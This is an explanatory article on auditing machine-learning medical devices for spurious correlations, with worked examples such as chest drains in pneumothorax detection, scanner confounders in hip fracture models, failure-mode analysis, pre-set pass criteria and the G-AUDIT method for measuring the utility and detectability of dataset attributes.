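# Auditing machine-learning medical devices for spurious correlations before and after deployment

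## What a spurious correlation is and why accuracy hides it

Machine-learning medical devices are software products that use an X-ray, a tissue slide, a heart trace or a health record to estimate whether a patient has a given disease. Developers give a model many past cases with known diagnoses, and an automatic procedure finds a rule that reproduces those diagnoses. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a diagnosis that holds in the collected data but is not a sound basis for diagnosing new patients. When a model learns to rely on such a link, the link is called a shortcut and the feature is called the cue. Examples of cues are a chest drain, a ruler beside a mole, and the signature of one scanner. An audit is a planned investigation of what a model's predictions depend on and which patients its errors affect. A model that relies on a shortcut can still score very well on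 accuracy, so accuracy figures cannot replace an audit.

### Training and testing a diagnostic model

To build a model that looks for one disease in chest X-rays, developers collect images and label each "disease" or "no disease", often by running software over the radiologists' written reports. They then split the images at random into a training set and a smaller test set. The model is usually a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns each image into a score between 0 and 1. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to move each image's score towards its label. The developers then freeze the numbers and run the model on the test set, which was not used in training.

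This training procedure doesn't specify which features the model should use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a model trained this way picks up any feature that reliably separates the labels in its training data.

Three measures summarise the test results. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device clears. Both depend on the threshold score at which the device flags a patient. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on this threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers can compute all three on their own held-out images or on data from hospitals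 that supplied none of the training data, which is called an external test.

### A model that detects only drains

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain between the ribs to let out trapped air, and 80 of the 100 already have one. So do 45 of the other 900, for unrelated reasons.

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
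|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No collapsed lung | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A model that has learned to recognise only drains would flag 125 patients. Its sensitivity would be 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its specificity 855 out of 900, or 95%. Its accuracy would be 93.5%, and its AUC, counting ties as half, would be 0.875. These are respectable figures for a diagnostic product, but the model would miss all 20 patients with an untreated collapsed lung, who need it most. The 80 it finds already have a tube in the chest because a doctor diagnosed them earlier.

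The overall AUC is 0.875, which hides the model's failure on patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain. These patients tie with the 855 who have neither and rank below the 45 who have a drain but no collapsed lung, so the AUC for this group is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain rank above the 855 and tie with the 45, which gives an AUC of 0.975. The overall AUC is high because it weights the two groups by size, and patients with a drain outnumber those without one four to one among those with a collapsed lung.

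### The chest drain in real models

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case like this one, in a public reproduction of a prominent chest X-ray model. The model's data were 112,120 images of 30,805 patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist read through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had no drain. He then marked the drains in the test set and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

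The three AUCs were probably calculated with different comparison patients. If the patients had been the same, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91, but the reported figure differs. Anyone who reports an AUC for a subgroup (patients who share some property) should state which patients without the disease were included in the calculation.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) replicated the finding in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. They trained new models on CheXpert, a different public collection, and tested every group against the same kind of comparison image, without drains. The AUC was 0.85 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. A gap like this is strong reason to suspect that a model relies on the drain, but it does not prove it, because a collapsed lung that has not yet led to a drain may also be smaller and harder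 to see.

Later models vary a good deal. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, examined a commercial device trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and for patients without a drain it was not lower by more than 0.05, the margin they had set as clinically significant. The research team included the manufacturer's staff as well as Oakden-Rayner, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in classifiers built on a model trained on images and medical text together. This is weak reassurance, because software had supplied the drain labels for the patients without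 pneumothorax, and three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

Kina and Petersen (2026) report the most severe recent result in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They assembled a training set in which 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none, a weaker link than in the invented hospital above. A standard model reached an AUC of 0.995 on test patients who had both pneumothorax and a drain, or neither. On patients who had only one of the two, it scored 0.23, far below guessing, because it usually ranked those with only a drain above those with only pneumothorax. The test set held only 100 images. Harder cases alone would not explain the low score, since they would push the AUC towards 0.5 rather than this far below it. Kina and Petersen also tried foundation models, large networks that other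 teams had trained on broad collections of medical images. These did better overall, though a classifier built on one of them was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about the rest.

### Where cues come from

Behind most shortcuts stands a confounder, a variable that goes together both with the supposed explanation and with the outcome. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, give the example of a hospital's scanners. If patients at high risk of a fracture tend to go to one machine, and that machine leaves its own traces in the picture, then the traces predict fractures. They showed that a network could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, whereas it detected the fracture itself with an AUC of 0.78. (Later papers sometimes garble this. Cajas,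 Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, cite the study as showing that the scanner predicts the fracture perfectly, which it did not.)

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the confounders of medical images into patient confounders, such as sex or anatomy, and environmental ones, such as tags and image noise. Sorting cues by the process that produced them helps when an audit must also cover health records.

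A chest drain is there because the patient has already been treated. Cues left by treatment are especially dangerous because the patients still waiting for a diagnosis don't have them.

Human readers are least likely to notice cues that come from equipment and site. Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, pooled 11,223 retinal photographs from three public collections, and their best model sorted them into seven categories with 95.5% accuracy. When they audited the pooled data, they found that the width of the image file alone predicted the label for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) with 99.98% accuracy, because the collection an image came from almost completely determined its label. They withdrew their conclusion and rebuilt the dataset from a single source.

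Dermatologists draw on the skin around moles they intend to remove, and the ink shows up in the images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* reports that an earlier model rated several benign moles as more suspicious when there was ink beside them, which significantly lowered its specificity.

A model can use a patient's attributes as cues when a disease is more common in one group. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, and *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetic chest X-rays, notes that models can estimate age accurately from the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can also predict a patient's race. Age is often a legitimate part of a diagnosis, so judging whether a link to a patient attribute is spurious takes more thought than judging a link to a pen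 mark.

Health records reflect clinicians' behaviour as well as patients' biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so a sample at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. Badgeley and colleagues cite an analysis of laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths, in which the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did for 68% of the tests. A model that uses the timing therefore relies on the suspicions of the doctors it is supposed to advise.

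### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

A random split puts the same spurious correlation in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the pneumothorax cases in a collection have drains, about 80% of those in each set will have them. A model that detects drains instead of pneumothorax therefore scores well on the test images for the same reason it did in training.

In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on any test set with the same arrangement, so you cannot tell from a high score which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the objects,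 its performance dropped to random guessing because it had learned position.

A model's test score can even rise as the model relies more on a spurious correlation. Juodelyte and colleagues added a small tag to a growing share of the chest X-rays that showed a lung mass. As the link between tag and disease grew stronger, the AUC rose on test images with the same link and fell on images where only the healthy patients had the tag. In a parallel experiment with CT scans, the AUC on images with the link reversed fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for a model pretrained on everyday photographs. A developer who compared models by the ordinary test score would have favoured those that relied more on the tag.

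The same effect appears in real hospital data. The AUC of Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture model stayed at 0.77 on a random subset of the test patients. It fell to 0.52 on a subset in which patients with and without a fracture were matched on age, symptoms, scanner and other patient and hospital variables, and the confidence interval included 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. But when they repeated the test on another team's hip fracture model, with fewer variables available for matching, its AUC stayed at 0.99.

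Cross-validation, in which developers split the data several times and average the results, does not expose shortcuts either. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, point out that bias from how a hospital acquires its data spreads equally over every split. Across 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and discharge notes, they measured an average AUC of 0.87 on held-out data from the original source and 0.68 in external tests. Some of that drop must come from other differences between hospitals, such as how they label a disease. An external test is still much harder to pass than an internal one, but a model that relies on a shortcut can pass it if the outside hospitals share the cue, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns.

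### Shortcuts, random error and drift

Most of a model's errors have nothing to do with shortcuts. Random error comes from noisy images and too few training examples. It is scattered across all kinds of patients and shrinks as the training set grows. Shortcut errors fall on the patients for whom the link does not hold, always in the same direction, and more data of the same kind does not remove them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained their pneumothorax models on sets of 4,000 to 24,000 images. Between the smallest and largest sets, the AUC on CheXpert rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for cases with drains and from 0.70 to 0.77 for cases without, so most of the gap remained. On the NIH images, an external test for these models, the gap was wider and barely changed, from 0.17 with the smallest training set to 0.16 with the largest.

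Drift is a change over time in a device's performance, or in the patients, equipment, practice or outcomes where it is used. It can make a sound model perform worse, for instance when a hospital buys machines that produce fainter images. A shortcut is present from the end of training, but drift may reveal it. Suppose the doctors in the invented hospital begin to X-ray patients earlier, so that only 40 of every 100 people with a collapsed lung have a drain when the image is taken. The drain detector's sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%, although the model itself has not changed. Before the doctors changed their practice, its monthly results would have looked steady, with 20 of every 100 such patients missed.

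## Setting the scope: what to look for, with what access, and what counts as a pass

The drain detector in the invented hospital would have passed a check of overall accuracy, and nobody counts patients without drains separately unless they already suspect drains. An auditor therefore has to decide before testing which cues to suspect, what records and access the tests need, and which results would count as a failure. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this, adapted from a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for organisations auditing their own AI systems.

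### From intended use to follow-up

The procedure starts with the device's intended use, which covers the disease it looks for, the patients it is meant for, and who acts on its output. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale et al., 2022) applies it to a detector of hip fractures in emergency X-rays. When the detector finds a fracture, the hospital admits the patient under its orthopaedic team and books further scans if necessary. The auditors also write down the intended impact, which here included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. These statements help show which cues matter. If a hospital wants a device to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, a good score on patients who already have a chest drain is irrelevant.

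Next, the auditors map the care pathway from the machine that takes the image to the clinician who decides on treatment. They list what could fail at each step and rank the failures. They also obtain the model or a way to run it, along with earlier evaluations and descriptions of the training and test data. They then choose tests for the highest-ranked failures. Liu and colleagues recommend reading through individual errors, measuring performance in subgroups, and altering the inputs to see how the output changes.

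In the last stage, the auditors decide what to do about each finding. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add a human check, stop using the device on some patients, or withdraw it. For example, after the hip fracture detector made errors on deformed hips, the team proposed to monitor such cases, and to exclude them from the intended use if further evidence confirmed the problem. Each action needs a named person and a date for the next audit, or it is likely to lapse.

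### A failure-mode analysis of the hip fracture detector

A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions. Failure-mode analysis, an engineering method, scores each failure mode for severity and likelihood and combines the scores into a "risk priority number" that determines the order in which to address them.

In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no intervention needed) to 4 (possible injury or death), and occurrence ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The table below applies those scales to the same device. Its entries and scores are illustrative, with an occurrence of 2 assumed to mean roughly monthly and 3 roughly weekly.

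| Possible failure | Suspected cause | Consequence | Severity | Occurrence | Product | Test, and who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses many fractures at a new hospital | Threshold chosen on another hospital's images | Patient goes home with a broken hip | 4 | 3 | 12 | Sensitivity at the fixed threshold on local images (hospital) |
| Follows the scanner instead of the bone | Frail patients mostly went to one machine | Missed fractures on other machines | 4 | 2 | 8 | Sensitivity for each scanner (hospital and developer) |
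| Misreads deformed hips | Few such hips in the training data | Missed fracture or needless scan | 4 | 2 | 8 | Mark deformed hips and count errors (radiologist) |
| Flags a healthy hip | Shadow that resembles a fracture | Needless scan | 2 | 3 | 6 | Review of false alarms (radiologist) |
| Reads a hip with a metal implant | Automatic filter lets the image through | Unreliable result | 4 | 1 | 4 | Implant images sent to the filter (developer) |

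The first and third rows reflect what the team found. On 400 test images from the Adelaide hospital that supplied the training data, the detector had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 images from Stanford its AUC was still 0.980, but its sensitivity at the preset threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged clinically unusable. Its error rate was 2.5% overall on the Adelaide images and 50% on those with abnormal bones or joints, though there were only six of these. Nobody could have run the test in the second row on the Adelaide images, because the dataset did not record which scanner took each one.

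In the last two rows, multiplying the scores ranks a needless scan above a possible missed fracture because the scan happens more often. An auditor should therefore look at every entry with a severity of 4, however low its product. Liu and colleagues warn that the product does not measure safety and that nobody should use a cut-off to decide which risks are acceptable. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* did use a cut-off, 100 out of a possible 1,000, but only to choose which failures to study in detail, which is easier to defend.

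Many versions of the method add a third score for how likely staff are to overlook the failure. In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024) scored an imaging model's possible failures on scales of 1 to 10 and multiplied the scores. A hardware failure got 1 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 1 for being overlooked, which gives 5. A lack of robustness got 3, 8 and 10, which gives 240. It got the 10 because a user who knows nothing about a model's robustness has to assume that its errors will go unnoticed. That assumption also suits shortcuts, because the errors they cause look like any other output. The hip fracture team left this score out because most of the risks were hard to detect and would have scored about the same.

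### Drawing up a list of suspected cues

The best place to start is how the developer collected the data. For each step between the patient and the stored image, the auditor asks whether staff did it differently for people who had the disease. A datasheet helps by describing how the developer gathered, selected and labelled the cases, and a data flow diagram helps by showing each processing step and exclusion. Liu and colleagues argue that developers should hand over datasheets even when they keep the data private.

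Auditors should pay particular attention to what was excluded from the test data. The Stanford test images left out any X-ray with patient details printed into the picture, so the test could not have shown whether the detector had learned to rely on printed text. When a developer has pooled several collections, the auditor should ask which of them supplied the sick patients and which the healthy ones. That question would have exposed the problem with the retinal dataset in which the diagnosis could be told from the width of the image file.

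Clinicians and technicians know details that datasheets do not record, such as which patients go to the portable X-ray machine and who places the markers for left and right. Gerigoorian, Kloub and colleagues (2025), in *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging*, describe how a Stockholm hospital used such knowledge before AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Ten staff, including radiologists, radiographers and an IT manager, took part in sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. In the group sessions, they wrote down their ideas before discussing them, to avoid influencing one another. With two outside experts, they named 87 risks, which the researchers cut to 23 by removing overlaps and less relevant items. The list included breast implants and new mammography equipment, which could both affect the model's performance, but none of the risks the paper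 describes is a shortcut. The moderators had asked broad questions about what could go wrong. Staff would probably identify more cues if asked a narrower question, such as "How can you tell from this image that a colleague already suspects the disease?"

The rest of the list comes from published failures. Drains, skin ink, scanner signatures and the hour of a blood test have misled models or could do so. Liu and colleagues add side markers and shoulder position, which misled a COVID-19 detector. Searching by type of image as well as by disease helps, since a side marker can appear on an X-ray of any part of the body. Language models can suggest further entries. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, six physicists and developers each prompted a language model of their choice about a radiotherapy planning tool, looking for risks that human experts had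 overlooked.

For each cue, the auditor should note why it is associated with the disease, which patients lack that association, and whether existing records show the cue. If no record shows which patients had a drain, someone has to label the images by hand. This is slow, so the auditor can use the ranking from the failure-mode analysis to help decide which cues justify it.

### What each level of access permits

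| Access | What an auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, as in a typical hospital | Run chosen or edited images through the device and compare the results | Sensitivity and specificity, which need confirmed diagnoses |
| Outputs plus local records | Measure performance with and without a cue; compare patients matched on age, scanner or treatment | The training data and the model's internal values |
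| Training data and model weights, as at the developer | Search the training data for spurious correlations; examine the model's internal values; retrain without the cue | Local patients and practice, unless a hospital shares its records |

The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, set during training. Even the first row applies only if the hospital can submit images it chooses, and Liu and colleagues say developers should provide a way to do this.

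Auditors can also learn more from a device that reports a score than from one that reports only a yes or no. At Stanford the auditors had the scores, so they could see that the detector still ranked patients well and that the problem was the threshold. Lowering it from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. A hospital that received only "fracture" or "no fracture" would have known that the device missed a quarter of the fractures, but not that a new threshold might help.

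Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from a device's outputs alone. Liu and colleagues hold that running new cases through a device gives most of the benefit of seeing inside it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this access as the minimum for any audit, partly because an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer changes the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, are more sceptical because an auditor can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Outputs and good local records are usually enough to test for a suspected shortcut, but an auditor looking for unsuspected ones has a much better chance with the training data and the weights.

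Liu and colleagues give access to the full training data a low priority because a network can make almost no errors on its training cases and still fail in use. That is a good reason not to study errors on those cases, but a shortcut audit still needs the training data because the spurious correlation arose there, and a datasheet is unlikely to mention something like file width. If the developer won't release the data, a hospital can still ask for tables of the diagnoses by scanner, source hospital and image size.

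### Fixing the pass criteria before testing

An auditor who sets the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find a threshold, a subgroup or a margin that lets the device pass. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) explains that her team chose the hip fracture threshold on development data, because choosing it on the test images would have leaked information from the test into the model. The team found the threshold of 0.0001, however, by looking at the Stanford results, so a hospital would have to confirm it on new patients.

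The pass criterion should be based on sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, because sensitivity can fall sharply while AUC barely changes. Between Adelaide and Stanford, the detector's AUC fell by only 0.014, well within the 0.05 margin that Seah and colleagues used for their chest X-ray device, but its sensitivity fell by 20.5 percentage points.

A criterion for a pneumothorax detector might require the 95% confidence interval to rule out sensitivity being more than 10 percentage points lower in patients without a chest drain than in patients with one. Suppose the device detects pneumothorax in 90 of 100 patients with a drain and 86 of 100 without. The drop is 4 points, with a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100), or about 4.6 points. The interval runs from a gain of 5 points to a drop of 13, so the device does not pass. With the same percentages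 in two groups of 400, the largest drop in the interval would be 8.5 points, and the device would pass.

This criterion puts the burden of proof on the device. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor had presumed that the device was sound until the data showed otherwise, the device would have passed the test with 100 patients in each group, because the interval includes zero. Under that presumption, a smaller test is easier to pass. For a device that could miss a collapsed lung, it is safer to presume that the device relies on the cue and to collect more cases when the result is unclear.

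Three additions make the criterion harder to satisfy by accident:

- A minimum sensitivity for patients without the cue, since a device that performs equally badly in both groups shows no drop.
- A limit on false alarms among patients who have the cue but not the disease.
- A comparison with human readers on the same images, because patients without the cue may simply be harder to diagnose. The hip fracture detector's AUC was 0.999 for patients aged 61 to 80 and 0.988 for those over 80, but the radiologists' fell further, from 0.998 to 0.967.

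This kind of criterion suits only cues the auditor listed in advance. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results as a way to find possible problems, not to prove them, because the groups are often small and some will look bad by chance. The detector got three of the six abnormal hips wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 19% to 81%. A finding like that should be tested on a new, larger sample with its own criterion.

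The auditors should also agree beforehand what will happen if the device fails the audit. Liu and colleagues suggest "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which the hospital immediately takes the device out of use. Clinicians, managers and the developer can settle these more calmly before anyone depends on the device.

### Who should carry out the audit

The developer has the most access and knows the model best, but it has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to choose lenient criteria or leave an awkward cue off the list. The team that audited the hip fracture detector had built it themselves, and they published results that counted against it. However, they were academics without funding for the study, and a company with a launch date may be less frank.

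A hospital knows its own patients, equipment and habits, and it holds the records that show who had a drain and when, but it often lacks people who understand both medicine and machine learning. Liu and colleagues report that the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each practice appoint a suitably skilled radiologist to audit its AI regularly, and that such people are rare. A hospital also has conflicts of interest. Once it has paid for a device and rearranged its staffing, a bad result is expensive, and the Stockholm staff listed the cost of switching to another vendor among their risks. A hospital that builds its own models, as the radiology department in *State of the AI* does, has the same access as a developer and the same stake in the outcome.

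An independent auditor has the least to lose from a bad result, but depends on others for the model and the data. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by the audited organisation from third parties such as regulators and journalists. A hired auditor usually gets better access, but has an incentive to keep the client happy. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw, so both kinds of auditor should keep their test images secret.

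Liu and colleagues favour a joint audit by developers, users and health-care managers. Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, published a plan for one at a Birmingham hospital trust, where clinicians and the developer would examine a skin cancer device already in use. It would be sensible for the developer to search the training data, the hospital to test the device on its own patients, and an outsider to hold the criteria and check the results. No published study seems to compare what different auditors find in the same device, so the case for this arrangement rests on incentives and access. The audit report should state what access the auditors had, because a clean result is much weaker evidence if they examined only the device's outputs than if they also searched the training data.

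## Auditing the data before the model

An auditor who has the training data can start before running the model, or even before one exists. A cue can become a shortcut only if it is associated with the diagnosis, because otherwise using it wouldn't improve the model's score. It must also be detectable from the input. A model that receives only the image can't use a scanner's name stored in a separate file unless the scanner also leaves traces in the image.

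*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing), a method for measuring both properties. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The paper uses "attribute" to mean anything recorded about a case besides the diagnosis, such as age, scanner or year. An attribute's utility is the strength of its association with the diagnosis.

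### Measuring the association

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 hip X-rays, some from a scanner in the emergency department and the rest from one in the outpatient clinic.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scanner | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Outpatient scanner | 20 | 580 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The emergency scanner took 40% of the images, but its images include 80 of the 100 fractures. They would include about 40 if the scanner and the diagnosis were unrelated. The fracture rate is 20% in the emergency scanner's images and 3.3% in the other scanner's, a sixfold difference.

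G-AUDIT expresses this association as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible diagnoses. It is 0 when every patient has the same diagnosis and 1 when half have the disease. Here 10% of patients have a fracture, so H(Y) is 0.469 bits. The entropy is 0.722 bits among the emergency images and 0.211 among the outpatient images. The weighted average once the scanner is known, H(Y|A), is therefore 0.4 × 0.722 + 0.6 × 0.211 = 0.415 bits. The mutual information is 0.469 − 0.415, or about 0.054 bits.

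Although that is only 11% of the original uncertainty, a model that flagged every image from the emergency scanner would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 64% and an AUC of 0.72 without using any information about the bones. An auditor shouldn't dismiss an attribute because its utility is low.

Mutual information also works for attributes with many values, such as which of a dozen scanners was used. An attribute with more values appears more informative by chance alone, so Drenkow and colleagues correct for this. They also rescale the result so that 1 means a perfect match between attribute and diagnosis.

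### Measuring detectability

An auditor can test whether images reveal the scanner by training a network to predict the scanner from the image. Success on unseen images suggests that the scanner is detectable, but this result can mislead when the scanner is associated with the diagnosis. In the table above, 80% of the images with a fracture came from the emergency scanner, compared with 36% of those without. A network that could recognise fractures but nothing about scanners would therefore still predict the scanner better than chance.

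*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of G-AUDIT, demonstrated the problem with a made-up artifact. The researchers gave unaltered photographs of skin lesions "artifact" labels that were more common among malignant lesions. When the link between the label and malignancy was reasonably strong, networks predicted the label well above chance, even though the images contained no artifact. The label no longer appeared detectable once the researchers controlled for the diagnosis.

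G-AUDIT controls for it by training separate networks for each diagnosis. One network learns to name the scanner using only images with fractures, and another using only images without. Neither can gain anything by recognising fractures. The procedure for each attribute is as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts, typically three.
2. Hold out one part and train the networks on the others to predict the attribute.
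3. Record their predictions for the part held out, then repeat until every case has a prediction from a network that never saw it in training.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the true attribute A and the predicted attribute Â. This is the detectability, MI(A;Â).

With three parts and two diagnoses, each attribute requires six networks. Utility needs no training at all, only the labels and the recorded attributes.

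Separate networks are appropriate when the disease affects the input, as a fracture affects an X-ray. When the input helps cause the outcome, as when a patient's condition in intensive care leads to death, separating the cases by outcome creates false associations. Suppose injury and infection each raise the risk of death. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had an infection, even if the two are unrelated in patients generally. For such data, Drenkow and colleagues train one network on all the cases. If the direction of causation is unclear, an auditor can try both methods and compare the results.

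### Ranking the attributes

Drenkow and colleagues plot each attribute's detectability against its utility and rank those that are high on both first. They set no threshold because the values are not comparable across datasets. A clinician then has to remove from this ranking the attributes that are a legitimate part of the diagnosis, since a good clinical sign would also score high on both.

To translate utility into a loss of performance, the researchers add an artificial cue that a model cannot miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. The cue matches the diagnosis exactly at first, and they flip it in a random share of cases until its utility falls to the level they want. They then train a model on these data and test it on cases where the link between cue and diagnosis holds and on cases where it is completely reversed. The difference in AUC is an approximate upper limit on the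 performance loss that a real attribute of the same utility could cause.

The best evidence that the ranking predicts harm comes from Pavlak and colleagues, who added artifacts of known strength to skin images in 36 combinations. Their test detected the artifact in 32. The other four involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. The AUC fell further when the artifact's utility was higher, and among artifacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones generally lowered it more. These were artificial cues in one set of photographs, so the result supports the general principle more than any particular ranking in a hospital's data.

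### What G-AUDIT found in images, text and tables

The image dataset was ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which the team sorted into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Site on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
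| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top describe the file or when it was collected, not the patient. They are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The networks could infer the original height and width even after the team had resized every image to the same dimensions, so resizing does not remove this kind of cue. The estimated worst-case fall in AUC for the three attributes was about 0.2.

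Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, which makes it an unlikely shortcut in this collection. A model could still perform worse on some skin colours, and the finding doesn't carry over to other datasets. In HAM10000, a smaller collection that forms part of ISIC 2019, Pavlak and colleagues ranked skin colour as the second most worrying attribute, behind the source of the image and ahead of rulers and ink.

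The text dataset consisted of 5,201 short excerpts from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The task was to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, for instance by writing that a patient "claims" to do something. Its three versions covered the patient's credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or demeanour. For compliance and appearance, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so an audit limited to race and sex would have missed the attribute most likely to cause trouble. Specialty was also correlated with both, because the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

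The third dataset held 34,386 intensive-care records, with 40 features each, for predicting which patients would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. Treatments, including ventilation and the drug dopamine, were also highly detectable. Some attributes had enough utility to lower AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case. The clinician's judgement matters most here, because a patient on a ventilator is sicker, whereas a missing temperature may only reflect how a ward keeps its records.

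Drenkow and colleagues also compared these detectability scores with how well they could recover each attribute from the internal values of trained mortality models. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92 for six types of model. However, a model can encode an attribute without using it.

### Scanners, hospital routines and hip fractures

The hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues shows that the circumstances in which an X-ray is taken can reveal a lot about the diagnosis. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, 3% of them with a fracture, along with 5 facts about each patient and 14 about how the hospital had handled the case. Neural networks could predict all 19 from the image better than chance. They predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79.

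The researchers then predicted fractures without the images, using only what the hospital's systems had recorded by the time of the X-ray, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order. This model reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model, and adding the image did not improve it. Any auditor with the records can run this check. If the records alone predict the diagnosis about as well as the device does, the device's score is not evidence that it detects the disease.

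The image model's AUC fell to chance when Badgeley and colleagues tested it on fully matched patients. For each of the 207 test images with a fracture, they picked the most similar image without one, based on a list of variables. In a perfectly matched set, a variable such as the scanner no longer helps to tell the two groups apart. They repeated the matching with a longer list each time, and the intermediate results show which variables mattered.

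| Cases matched on | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The model would have looked sound if the researchers had matched on age and sex alone. The dependence appeared only when they included symptoms and hospital routines, which many audits leave out because nobody recorded them.

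The fall to 0.52 was so complete partly because of how the team built the model. They reduced each image to ten numbers before predicting fractures, and the model of scanner explained the variation in eight of those numbers better than any other variable. They also shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, which can blur a fine fracture line, and a strong association in the data is more dangerous when the disease itself is hard for the model to detect. The Adelaide model, which held up under a similar but less complete test, used a close-up of the hip at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and was trained on data with four times the fracture rate.

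### Knee X-rays and refried beans

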